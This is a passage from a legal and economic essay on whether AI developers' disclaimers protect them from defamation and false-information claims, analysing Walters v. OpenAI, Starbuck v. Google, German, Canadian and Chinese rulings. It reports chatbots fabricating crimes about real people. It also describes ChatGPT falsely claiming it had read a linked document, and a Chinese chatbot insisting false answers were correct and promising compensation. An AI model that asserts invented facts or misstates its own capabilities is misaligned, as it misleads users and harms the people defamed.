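Tone's argument also depends much less on disclaimers than it first appears to. If free speech law bars a claim over wrong information about mushrooms, the claim fails whether or not the publisher printed a warning. His main example also concerns a reader who acted on bad advice. Defamation is different, as ICLE acknowledges by listing it among the kinds of speech that American courts do not protect.

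### Pressure from customers

A disclaimer matters less if developers already have strong reasons to be accurate. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that companies often make products safer without any threat of liability, because customers avoid products they think are risky or pay less for them. They expect this pressure to be strongest for widely sold products, whose problems attract attention. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015) summarises their view as saying that consumers shift their expected harm back to the company through the market price. For this to happen, consumers must have some idea of the risk.

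ICLE applies the same reasoning to chatbots, whose users can compare products and switch when one keeps giving bad answers. Its example is Google, which quickly revised its chatbot after the public criticized its ideologically charged false output. In *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law*, the James Madison Institute also relies on users and competitors to punish bad design, although it thinks defamation law still matters.

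The model can include this pressure. Suppose lost customers make a developer bear 21% of the harm from its falsehoods, and liability adds 4%. Then q is 0.25, the developer spends $4 million, and 200 falsehoods remain. If a disclaimer removes the liability entirely, q falls to 0.21, spending falls to about $3.6 million, and falsehoods rise only to about 218.

Even this small effect leaves society about $1.4 million worse off, because the harm rises by about $1.8 million while the developer saves about $0.4 million on accuracy. But running the liability system also costs money. Polinsky and Shavell report that for every dollar victims of product accidents receive, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. Liability payments here come to $0.8 million, so legal expenses at that rate would use up more than half of the $1.4 million benefit of keeping liability.

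The disagreement about incentives is therefore mostly about whether a warning defeats a legal claim by itself or only if the developer also took real care, and how much of the harm developers would bear anyway. Someone who thinks courts will demand care, or that customers punish errors severely, can accept disclaimers without expecting much more false output.

However, this pressure does little to protect people who are not a company's customers. Polinsky and Shavell themselves write that market forces do not penalise a company for harming strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill, and that the case for liability is stronger when strangers are harmed.

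Volokh's *The First Stab Theory*, in The Volokh Conspiracy, considers the argument that AI output is a valuable first step in research, which users should then check. He calls this perhaps the strongest argument for immunity, but imagines a search that routinely produces a false quotation about a doctor's malpractice. A prospective patient can easily choose another doctor, so has little reason to investigate. Each patient loses almost nothing, but the doctor may lose her practice. The patients may even be grateful for the warning, and so have no reason to switch to a more accurate product.

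For falsehoods of this kind, the 21% in the example may be close to zero. If liability still contributes 4%, 500 falsehoods remain. The disclaimer, which barely mattered in the earlier example, now doubles that number to 1,000 by removing liability.

Customers and strangers are not completely separate groups. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* mentions an objection by the legal scholars Goldberg and Zipursky that the line between them may be very difficult to draw. Chatbots make it harder, because a person who looks himself up is both the customer and the subject of any falsehood in the answer. More importantly, many improvements in accuracy benefit both groups. If customers dislike invented facts about products, and a developer responds by training its model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information, that training will probably also reduce invented accusations against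 strangers.

That spillover covers only the improvements that customers want. They may pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes overall, but they are unlikely to pay more for one that verifies a criminal accusation about a stranger before repeating it, or for a complaints office that answers the stranger quickly. If a disclaimer removes the threat of liability, developers have the least reason to keep those measures.

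## Disclaimers in American defamation cases

American courts have had few chances to decide whether a disclaimer removes that threat. Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, part of Volokh's running tally, counts nine American defamation claims over AI output. At least two have produced a detailed ruling on disclaimers. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, Judge Tracie Cason of Georgia ruled for the developer on 19 May 2025, after both sides had gathered their evidence. In *Starbuck v. Google*, neither side had yet gathered evidence when a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a claim on 24 July 2026. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the Georgia court had also let Walters's claim proceed at that early stage, in January 2024.

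### Riehl's conversation with ChatGPT

Fred Riehl, the journalist who received the false accusation against Walters, edited AmmoLand.com, a gun rights news site. He had used ChatGPT since January 2023, partly to write first drafts of articles. On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation sued Bob Ferguson, the attorney general of Washington state, over how his office had investigated the group. Riehl received a press release with a link to the complaint, so he knew roughly what the case was about. According to OpenAI's brief, he then pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT and asked for a summary. The summary was accurate.

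Riehl then started a new conversation, gave ChatGPT only the link to the complaint, and asked for a list of the accusations against the defendant. ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet and could not retrieve documents. When Riehl entered the link again, ChatGPT apologised, claimed to have reviewed the document, and described a lawsuit about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. Riehl asked once more whether it could read the link. ChatGPT answered that it could and named the treasurer as Mark Walters.

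Riehl had good reasons to doubt this. He knew Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer or managed its money. He searched online for the accusation and found nothing, and the case number ChatGPT gave him belonged to an unrelated lawsuit. When he asked about news reports, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021, some twenty months before the foundation sued. He called the foundation's head, Alan Gottlieb, who told him the story was "completely made up". According to Loeb & Loeb, his checks took no more than an hour and a half. Riehl never published the story, and when he and Walters entered the same prompts the next day, the error did not recur.

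Riehl had encountered both blanket disclaimers and specific warnings. The blanket disclaimers were the notice at sign-up, the line under the text box, and a clause in the terms of use that told users to evaluate the accuracy of output, if necessary by having a person review it. He had accepted those terms twice, the second time when he bought a subscription on the day of the conversation. The specific warnings came during the conversation, when ChatGPT wrote that it could not open the link and that its knowledge ended in 2021.

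The message about the link was the warning Riehl needed, because it meant that ChatGPT would have to invent any summary of the document. But ChatGPT contradicted the message at the next prompt. According to *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, Riehl testified that he did not believe the message because ChatGPT had made convincing statements that it had internet access. A specific warning is usually more useful than a blanket disclaimer, but only if the model does not contradict it.

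The two sides disagreed about what Riehl believed. OpenAI cited his testimony that parts of the output were "nonsensical" and that he could not trust ChatGPT. Monroe, Walters's lawyer, cited testimony from the same deposition that Riehl was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters". Riehl's business partner also thought the accusation could be true, and advised him to check with Gottlieb. Both accounts may be right. Riehl was sure that ChatGPT was not describing the complaint he had linked, but for a while he thought it might have found a different lawsuit in files the public could not see.

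### The grounds for the ruling

Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter. As Tedone explains, she had three independent reasons: the output had no defamatory meaning, Walters had not proved fault, and he had not proved damages.

The warnings mattered most to the finding on whether the output could be read as fact. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), a law firm's summary, Cason held that a reader in Riehl's position could not have concluded that the output communicated "actual facts". Goldman quotes her description of that reader as someone who knew "from past experience" that ChatGPT could give fictional answers and who had received repeated disclaimers. According to Calvert's account for AEI, Cason also relied on ChatGPT's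 messages that it could not open the link and had no information about the period when the foundation sued. The blanket disclaimers were only one of several facts behind the finding.

Cason wrote that such a reader would not have believed the accusation "without attempting to verify it". This is an odd reason to deny that a statement is defamatory, because a reader who tries to verify an accusation has taken it seriously. The reasoning works for Riehl, who could call the supposed victim of the theft, but it is harder to apply to a reader who must decide without any way to check.

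Cason also found that Riehl did not believe the output, which in Georgia is enough to defeat defamatory meaning. The disclaimers contributed to this only if they caused his disbelief, and his testimony suggests that it came mainly from what he knew about Walters and the foundation. This finding was also her most doubtful, because a court deciding a motion for summary judgment has to view the facts in the light most favourable to the party opposing it, and Riehl had testified that he suspected Walters.

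Cason held that Walters was a public figure, at least in debates about gun rights, so he had to prove actual malice. Monroe had argued that there was no public controversy about embezzlement at the foundation until ChatGPT fabricated one. To show malice, Monroe cited OpenAI's warnings and a remark by its chief executive, Sam Altman, that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anybody on Earth. The warnings and the remark were both about ChatGPT as a whole, and there was no evidence that anybody at OpenAI had seen the accusation against Walters before Riehl did.

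Walters would have lost even under the easier test of negligence because he had no expert evidence. Cason counted the warnings as part of the care OpenAI took. Without them, Walters could have argued that a careful company would have warned its users, but he would still have needed evidence for that.

The court found that Walters could not recover damages, for reasons almost entirely unrelated to disclaimers. Walters testified that he was not claiming to have suffered harm, and he had told friends about the "massive publicity" that the case brought him. Georgia law presumes harm when someone falsely accuses a person of a crime, but his admission rebutted the presumption. He could not recover punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, as Georgia law requires. Monroe replied that a request would have been pointless, because Riehl already knew the truth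 and OpenAI could not retract in one conversation what ChatGPT had written in another. A chatbot's falsehood is indeed harder to correct than a newspaper's, because it may exist only in one user's conversation.

| Finding for OpenAI | Support other than blanket disclaimers | Likely result without them |
|---|---|---|
| A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not take the output as fact | ChatGPT's specific warnings and Riehl's experience of earlier errors | Probably the same, but less certain |
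| Riehl did not believe the output | His knowledge of Walters and the foundation | The same, if the finding was right |
| No negligence | Unrebutted expert evidence, and no evidence from Walters about reasonable care | Probably the same |
| No actual malice | No evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew of the output | The same |
| No damages | Walters's own admission and his failure to ask for a correction | The same |

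### Whether OpenAI would have won without the warning

OpenAI would almost certainly have won without its blanket disclaimers, so they probably saved it nothing in damages. Walters admitted that he had suffered no harm, which was enough to defeat his claim. Goldman thinks Walters should have dropped the case as soon as he admitted this, and cautions that the ruling offers only limited lessons because the claim was so weak.

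Later defendants can still use the ruling, because Cason wrote that the lack of defamatory meaning was sufficient by itself. Lawyers disagree about how far that finding extends. The law firm Benesch reads her as holding that the output had no defamatory meaning because OpenAI explicitly warns users that ChatGPT's output may be inaccurate. On that reading, any developer could protect itself with a similar notice, which Goldman says would make this whole genre of litigation "moot".

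*Defamation in the AI Era*, a client alert from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, ties the finding to four facts: ChatGPT warned Riehl that it could not access the document, OpenAI's terms of use mentioned inaccuracies, Riehl had the real complaint, and he quickly recognised the fabrication. Only the terms of use are a blanket disclaimer. The alert's narrower reading fits Cason's words better, since she described a reader with Riehl's experience, not just any user. Her ruling is a trial court's order, so it does not bind courts in other states on either reading.

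The difference matters for a claimant with a better case. Suppose a small-business owner who has never used ChatGPT asks it about two local accountants. It answers, without any caveat, that one of them embezzled money from a client. The owner believes this and hires the other, and the rejected accountant later finds out why. The accountant is a private person who has lost income, and the owner had no document to check the answer against. Only one of Quinn Emanuel's four facts, the terms of use, is present here. The accountant would lose on Benesch's reading but could win on Quinn Emanuel's, so a blanket disclaimer could change what a developer expects to pay in cases like this.

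A law clinic at New York University proposed a test for fault that would depend much less on warnings. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* reports that the clinic suggested courts require a claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, as in product liability, that would have prevented the output. A notice to readers would not rebut such a claim, because the test concerns how the developer built the product. Walters could plausibly have argued that OpenAI should have trained ChatGPT to keep refusing to summarise the link, since it correctly refused at first but complied when Riehl asked again. He would have needed an expert to show that OpenAI could have done this in 2023 at a reasonable cost.

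### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025, having already settled a similar claim against Meta. He listed 22 statements that he says Google's AI products generated between 14 August and 17 October. They include accusations of sexual assault, stalking, shooting a man in the leg, and involvement in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Google did not argue that any of them were true. It asked the court to dismiss the claim before discovery, when the parties have to exchange evidence.

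Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, refused to dismiss the case, so Google has to defend it (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). A Delaware judge deciding a motion to dismiss must accept the claimant's factual allegations and let the case continue if success is possible, even if it is unlikely. The ruling therefore does not establish that Google defamed Starbuck or that Google's disclaimers would fail at trial. Nor does it establish that AI output can be defamatory, which Google accepted only for the purposes of the motion.

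Google argued that no reasonable person could have relied on the statements, because it warns users about accuracy, and that the warnings negated any inference of actual malice. It cited *Walters* for both arguments. Matthew Macdonald, who argued the motion for Google, had been one of OpenAI's lawyers in that case.

This time, Starbuck's complaint did not mention a disclaimer, and the papers before the court did not include one. Google asked Judge Adams to take judicial notice of its disclaimers, which means accepting them as established without the usual evidence. Adams declined because nothing showed which disclaimers Google had presented to the people who read the statements about Starbuck. Adams also had no evidence of the disclaimer's wording, its prominence at the time, or how it appeared to users researching Starbuck.

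Google may find those questions hard to answer, since it has changed its notices over time and Starbuck's claim covers several products. If other courts ask for the same evidence, a sentence in the help pages will not be enough, and developers will need records of what users saw. That would give developers a reason to make warnings more prominent and keep better records, but not to make the output more accurate.

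Adams had other reasons for not following *Walters*. Cason had ruled after discovery, with expert evidence that Walters did not rebut, whereas Starbuck had not yet been able to obtain evidence from Google. Delaware law also requires only that a third party would understand the statement as defamatory, not that the recipient believed it, so Riehl's disbelief would not have decided the case there. A disclaimer could still matter in Delaware by changing what a reasonable reader would understand, but Adams left that question for later.

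The two judges drew different conclusions from readers' attempts to check. Cason had counted a reader's need to verify against finding a defamatory meaning. Starbuck alleges that a woman asked him whether there were assault allegations against him, and that another person said they believed he had taken part in the Capitol riot. Adams observed that both had sought Starbuck's confirmation, which suggested that they had not immediately dismissed what they read. Adams's inference seems closer to how people behave. Someone who asks an acquaintance about an assault allegation is no longer sure that it is false, and others who read the same thing may avoid the acquaintance without asking.

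Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately engineered its AI to defame him, whereas Walters had relied on OpenAI's general knowledge that ChatGPT made things up. Adams noted that Google had cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of intentional falsehood. It is hard to see how a warning about mistakes would help Google against a claim that the falsehoods were deliberate.

The evidence of deliberate design is thin, however. It consists largely of text that Google's AI generated for Starbuck, describing its own "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google executives dislike. The AI is also his source for the claim that 2,843,917 users received falsehoods about him. Google objected that he could not accuse the AI of routinely misrepresenting the truth and then ask the court to believe its admissions. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) describes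 the theory as "sensational", as did Adams. The judge let the theory stand only because there had been no discovery. A model that generates likely text can produce a false confession as easily as a false accusation, so Google's objection will probably be more persuasive at a later stage.

### What a complaint changes

Starbuck's allegations that he complained repeatedly are stronger. In December 2023 he posted publicly, tagging Google and its chief executive, that Google's chatbot, which had linked him to a white supremacist, was giving false information about him. A Google employee, Carla Sonnenberg, contacted him the same day, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had tried and failed to help and had resigned. Starbuck says he then sent written notices, which Google's legal department received, on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements in the lawsuit came after those notices.

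A general warning can stop protecting a company after a complaint, because the company then knows which statement is in dispute. In Georgia, OpenAI could cite its warnings as a sign of care partly because nobody had told it about the error before Walters sued. Once a complaint identifies the accusation, an employee can check it. If the employee finds it false and the company could stop it but does nothing, the company is knowingly letting its product repeat a specific falsehood, even if it has warned users that the product makes mistakes.

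Adams accepted this as one way Starbuck might prove actual malice. Starbuck will have to show what the notices contained, since neither side had given them to the court. The accusation about the Capitol riot is the clearest candidate, because it appears on four dates in August 2025 and a notice that identified it would have covered each repetition. But a notice in August could hardly have told Google about the shooting story if its AI first invented that story in October. Google would have known that its AI kept falsely accusing Starbuck of crimes, which is more than knowing that it fabricates things in general but less than knowing about the particular statement. Adams did not decide whether that would be enough to prove actual malice.

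Starbuck will also have to connect the knowledge to the people responsible for the publication, because American law requires someone who sues an organisation to prove actual malice in those people. The notices went to Google's lawyers, but Adams would not assume that the legal department had no part in policing what the AI produced. Monroe had attacked a similar argument by OpenAI in Georgia. He argued that if a claimant must name a person who knew, a company could release a machine that publishes without human involvement and never be liable. A complaint makes that outcome less likely, because somebody at the company has to read it.

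Google also argued that Starbuck should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem. Adams knew of no binding authority that required a complaint to do this. The point will still matter at trial, because a company that tried and failed to suppress a falsehood is less culpable than one that ignored it. Sonnenberg's email could be used to show either that Google tried or that it ignored the problem.

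Even a detailed complaint affects only the question of fault. The argument that a disclaimer removed the defamatory meaning depends on what the reader sees, which a complaint does not change. If a court followed Benesch's reading of *Walters*, the claim would fail whatever the developer knew, and the developer could ignore complaints as long as its disclaimer stayed on the page.

Making developers liable only after a complaint would have a limited effect on accuracy. Developers would have a legal reason to answer complaints quickly, but a company that suppressed each falsehood as soon as it was reported would pay nothing, however many new ones its model produced. People who never learned of a falsehood about themselves would get no protection.

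That strategy works only if the company can reliably suppress individual falsehoods, and a third case suggests this may be difficult. James Keene, a self-described former FBI operative whose story Apple TV dramatised in *Black Bird*, is suing Google in a federal court in Illinois. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that in May 2025 Google said he was serving a life sentence without parole and cited Wikipedia, whose article did not say so. Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September 2026. In an amended complaint on 14 October, Keene alleged that an AI Overview had repeated the claim about a life sentence that June, and that false statements continued until at least late September, long after he says he told Google.

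These allegations are unproven, and Bot Mutiny reported the day after the filing that Google had not yet responded. If true, they are better evidence of knowledge than the changing list of crimes attributed to Starbuck, because the core of the falsehood stayed the same for over a year. They would also mean that Google either did not try to stop the falsehood or could not. A developer that cannot reliably suppress individual falsehoods has to reduce fabrication generally to avoid liability for them, so in that situation a rule based on complaints would do more for accuracy. The reference to Wikipedia would also weaken a defence based on disclaimers, because it gave readers a specific reason to believe the statement, which a slight, general doubt about every statement may not outweigh.

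### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, says it has the evidence of harm that Walters lacked. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, Wolf River's sales representatives noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024. Former customers allegedly said they had backed out after Google searches indicated that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government body had ever sued Wolf River. The company sued Google in Minnesota state court in March 2025. It put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million (Reason, 2026).

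Few of the facts that helped OpenAI in Georgia seem to be present here. The customers were using a search engine, so some of them may not have asked for AI output or seen it make errors. Nothing suggests that they had documents exposing the falsehood, as Riehl did. If the allegations are true, they believed what they read and acted on it. Like the patients in Volokh's example, they could easily go elsewhere, so they had little reason to investigate. If the court treats Wolf River as a private claimant, the company will generally need to prove only negligence.

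Google could reply that it told users to check the summaries, although a Munich court rejected a similar defence in May 2026. If the Minnesota court follows Adams's approach, Google will first have to prove what its label looked like in late 2024 and that these customers saw it. Google could also deny that the AI output caused the cancellations, and Wolf River could lose on that point even if the court gives the label no weight.

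In January 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent the case back to state court without deciding what effect Google's warnings had. He held that Google had asked too late to move it to federal court. Mealey's *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a letter claiming more than $24 million in damages had already put Google on notice that the federal courts had jurisdiction. If Google eventually wins in state court because of its label, the ruling will support blanket disclaimers much more strongly than *Walters* does, because this claimant lost customers who believed the falsehood.

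## Disclaimers before courts in Germany, Canada and China

Two German publishing companies had much the same grievance against Google as Wolf River, and on 28 May 2026, less than four months after they first complained, they won most of their case. They sought a court order to stop Google from repeating false statements, rather than money. German law allows such an order without proof that anyone was careless, so disclaimers are less useful to the defendant, which gains nothing by citing them as evidence of care.

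### A false scam alert in Munich

The larger company owns twelve publishing brands and sells their books and magazines through an online shop called Verlagshaus24. On 20 January 2026 a Google search for the shop's name and the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview that began, in PPC Land's translation, "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices". According to the overview, the company lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, demanded money from people who had already paid, and changed its name to avoid identification. Six days later another overview added a claim about invoices for "Premium Gold packages" after telephone calls that many recipients could not remember. Google's autocomplete function also suggested the word "scam" to users who typed the company's name.

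Google's AI apparently confused the publishers with other firms. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

German courts can order anyone who infringes another person's rights to stop, even if the infringer was not at fault. The Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, has been more lenient with search engines, which have to act only after someone tells them about an obvious violation. It reasoned that a search engine cannot investigate every page it lists, and that people could hardly use the internet without search engines.

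In LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts held that neither reason applied to AI Overviews. People can find websites through ordinary links, so they do not need the overview. Google could have found this error just by comparing its own text with the pages it cited. None of those pages connected the publishers with the other firms, which was the court's main reason for treating the overview as Google's own statement. The overview also answered the question with a "yes", arranged the accusations under its own headings, and added advice on what to do.

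The court also worried that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue. The websites had not made the accusations, and under the rule for search engines, Google could have ignored any falsehood that was not obvious at first sight.

Google had to show that the damaging factual claims were true, whereas Walters had to prove that OpenAI was at fault. Google cited negative customer reviews of the company, but these complained about service and order handling, and none showed that the company had tricked anyone into a subscription. The court also gave Google's freedom of speech less weight than a person's, because an algorithm produced the accusations and they expressed nobody's convictions.

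The court rejected two of the publishers' requests. One was to ban a claim that they worked with a debt collector. The publishers had not disproved the claim, and the court did not consider it damaging enough to require Google to prove it. The other was to ban a statement that they sold subscriptions by dubious means, which the court found in neither overview. That seems to be a mistake, because the first overview, as LG München I reproduces it, ends with almost exactly those words.

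### Whether the court rejected an accuracy warning

Google argued in writing that the links showed users the content came from other websites, so Google was not visibly taking responsibility for it. At the hearing, its lawyers added that users know they must check AI's answers and not trust them blindly.

The court rejected the first argument because the overview did not rest only on other websites' content but added its own compilation and evaluation, including the false connection with the other firms. The court conceded that users may be able to check the links and may know that they need to, but held Google responsible anyway. Someone who makes a false statement is normally still liable if the audience could have disproved it with further research. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers. They protect people from a false headline that, like an AI Overview, makes sense by itself,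 even if the article inside corrects it.

The court found that the overview contained no hint that its content might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. It did not reject a warning such as "AI can make mistakes". The judgment records that Google relied on what users supposedly know, but not that it relied on any displayed warning. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, a post on an Oxford University law blog, also understands the court to have found no visible warning.

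The screenshots in the judgment do not show a warning either, although the parties may have cropped them. A menu next to the overview opened a box with more information about the source, but the court did not discuss it when considering what readers would understand. If Google displayed its usual label only after users pressed "Show more", as the Irish Examiner found for health questions, most people may not have seen the label.

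In the next case, Google could therefore argue that a prominent label would have changed the result. German courts interpret a statement in the context visible to its audience, which would include a label directly above the text. But the rest of the court's reasoning makes this argument difficult. From a label advising them to check, readers learn only that they could disprove the statement, and that possibility does not normally excuse the person who made it. The court also observed that the overview would be much less useful if everyone regarded it as unreliable and had to open every link. Volokh similarly doubts that an AI company could sell its chatbot as a source of fiction.

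The answer to this open question affects developers' incentives. If a larger label is enough, adding one will be Google's cheapest response to the ruling, and Google won't have to make the overviews more accurate. If no blanket label is enough, Google will have to correct the overviews or stop showing them for searches of this kind.

### What happened after the complaint

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February and also sent the letter by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address, and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced much the same accusations, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

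At some point before the judgment, the overview changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm mentioned in similar contexts. This is a much better result than the blocked names in ChatGPT because it corrects the confusion that caused the error. However, Google attributed the change to an update through machine learning, and the judgment does not establish that the complaint contributed to it.

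Google argued that there was no longer a risk of repetition. The court disagreed, because Google had not made a binding promise backed by a penalty and its algorithms might produce the old text again. If they do, Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that the company would appeal, and no outcome has been reported since.

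On 24 September, a regional court in Aachen followed the Munich ruling. The lawyer Pfitzer (2026) writes in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* that the claimant was a doctor who had recently left a senior position at a university hospital. On 28 August a colleague told him about the results of a search for his name and the German word for suspension from work. Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers than the overviews, attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits that all concerned another former professor. He complained to Google that day, but Google replied that it would do nothing, and a lawyer's letter also failed.

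The Aachen court banned three versions of the text less than four weeks after the colleague's discovery. It found that Google could easily have checked the statements by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have identified the statements as false. This test is risky because a chatbot may agree with an objection even if it is wrong, and Google's AI has also given Starbuck a confession of deliberate bias that should not be taken at face value. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich court suggested, would be a better check.

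Pfitzer opens his article by asking whether it is enough for a search company to point out that its technology makes mistakes. He does not report that the Aachen court discussed a warning. The outcome suggests that a general notice about errors is not enough after two specific complaints, but it leaves open what effect a prominent label would have before the first complaint.

### The clinic in Hamm

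The Higher Regional Court in Hamm came closer to deciding whether users know that chatbots are unreliable. A consumer association had sued a cosmetic clinic whose website had a chatbot for questions and appointments. In April 2025 the chatbot told a user that the clinic's two managing directors, both doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither had completed specialist training. In response to further questions, the chatbot gave the directors two other specialist titles that do not exist in Germany.

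The clinic was a deployer. It said that another company had developed the chatbot and had given the chatbot only the clinic's own texts, which contained no false information about the directors' qualifications. If that is true, the chatbot fabricated the titles.

The clinic argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and so check the answers, and that they would in any case look at the doctors' profiles on the website, which were correct. It did not cite a displayed warning. The court replied that consumers do not generally know that chatbots make mistakes. It thought that many place particular trust in computer-generated answers because they consider machines less prone to error than people. It also doubted that the clinic would have used a chatbot to communicate with customers if it had expected them to distrust the answers.

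The clinic switched the chatbot off immediately after the association's first letter. It then instructed the chatbot to give neutral answers to questions about specialists and added a filter that suppressed the German word for a specialist doctor. The court reasoned that if the problem was so easy to fix afterwards, the clinic could have fixed it before launch. That reasoning gives deployers an incentive to test obvious questions in advance, which a rule based only on complaints would not.

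The clinic had also employed doctors who really were specialists, and a repair that filtered out the word would stop the chatbot from naming their qualifications too. Suppressing the subject was enough to end the violation, so the clinic had no legal reason to make the chatbot answer correctly.

The claim concerned misleading advertising, so the association had to show that the false titles could influence a consumer's decision, not that anyone had booked treatment because of them. As Vetrugno reports, the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could give Germany its first authoritative answer on whether businesses may rely on consumers' awareness of AI errors.

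### Grok in Hamburg and perfumes in Berlin

On 23 September 2025, the Hamburg regional court issued an interim order against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, over Grok's statement on the social network X that Campact, a campaign group funded by donations, received its money from taxpayers. Vetrugno says the order applied personality rights, which protect reputation in German law, to a chatbot's fabrication, and mentions no argument about warnings. The order supports the view that developers are responsible for their chatbots' statements, but is weak evidence about the legal effect of disclaimers.

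Google won in LG Berlin II (2026), decided four days after the Munich ruling. A perfume distributor objected that AI Overviews and AI Mode listed cheap imitations ("dupes") of its brands when users asked for them. The distributor relied on trade mark and competition law and did not claim that the lists were false, so the main question was whether Google was using the brand names in its own commercial communication.

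The Berlin court held that it was not. It reasoned that a normally informed and reasonably attentive user understands that the AI summarises other people's websites in a new format, so Google does not have to distance itself from the content. The court would have reached the same view even if the AI had not expressly cited its sources. The distributor had complained that Google did not label the text as other people's statements, and nobody argued about an accuracy warning. The court considered the label unnecessary because users already knew that the statements were other people's.

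The Berlin and Munich courts disagree about how much control Google has over the answers from the same AI product. The Berlin court thought that Google does not steer their content, which depends on what third parties have published. The Munich court held Google responsible because only Google can influence the algorithms. The law firm SKW Schwarz thinks the two decisions together give initial guidance on when courts will treat an AI answer as the provider's own statement.

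One way to reconcile the Berlin and Munich decisions is to ask whether the answer came from its sources. The perfume lists summarised websites that compared the perfumes, while no website had connected the Munich publishers with a scam. That distinction makes legal sense, but users cannot see it unless they open the links, because a faithful summary and a fabricated one look the same and have the same links beside them. If courts applied the Berlin view to false statements, they would protect Google on the grounds that users believe the text comes from other websites, even though that belief is wrong in those cases.

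PPC Land mentions an earlier Frankfurt case that fits this explanation. In September 2025 the regional court there accepted in principle that a false overview could be unlawful, but rejected the claim because the overview in question was not false.

### The correct page at Air Canada

A Canadian case had already tested the argument that customers should check a chatbot against other information. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a normal ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page that contradicted it and correctly stated that the airline did not grant the reduction after travel.

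Air Canada refused the application Moffatt made after his flight, so he took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims, which decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The airline also pointed out that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link.

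Air Canada did not explain to the tribunal why a customer should have to check one part of its website against another, or why the page should be more trustworthy than the chatbot. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The link in the chatbot's answer was more useful than a blanket disclaimer because it led directly to the information that would have exposed the error. If the link did not make Moffatt's reliance on the answer unreasonable, a general notice under the chat box is unlikely to do so. But the link gave him no reason to suspect that the linked page contradicted the answer. A notice that read "do not buy a ticket on the basis of this answer" would have given him one, and the tribunal did not have to consider such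 a warning.

The case also carries less legal authority than its fame suggests, because small-claims decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and it may not have been a language model. The more important difference for incentives is that Air Canada was telling its own customer about its own prices. It could have found the error by comparing the chatbot's answers with its published rules, and it already had a commercial reason to care about customers like Moffatt before the case reached a tribunal.

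### Warnings as part of care in Hangzhou

The provider's warnings did help in China. In January 2026, Chinese media reported that the Hangzhou Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes, had ruled in what they called the country's first lawsuit over an AI hallucination. In June 2025, a user surnamed Liang had asked an AI app about a university and received false information about its campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot replied that the information was correct, promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested suing in the same court. It acknowledged the error only when Liang showed it the university's official information.

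Liang sued for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company behind it, because an AI is not a legal person and the company had not authorised it to make promises. The court also classified the chatbot as a service, not a product, so Liang could not rely on strict product liability and had to show that the company was at fault.

For ordinary false information, the court looked at the provider's duties to warn users conspicuously that output may be inaccurate and to take the technical measures common in its industry to improve reliability. The company had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents before the model answers. The court concluded that the company had taken reasonable care.

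This is close to the rule Calvert hopes for in America. It has the same weakness as the Georgia court's comparison of OpenAI with its competitors, since the whole industry may do too little.

The Hangzhou court went beyond blanket disclaimers in one respect. It expected the provider to give a clear warning with any answer that affects a major interest, such as the user's life or health. A company that relies only on the disclaimer under its chat box might therefore lose a case about medical advice. To comply, the company would also have to identify dangerous questions, and a system that can do that can also decline to answer them or check its sources more carefully.

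As in *Walters*, the warnings probably did not save the company any money. Liang's claim failed because Liang had not shown that the false information led to a loss, which was enough to defeat it.

### Orders to stop and claims for damages

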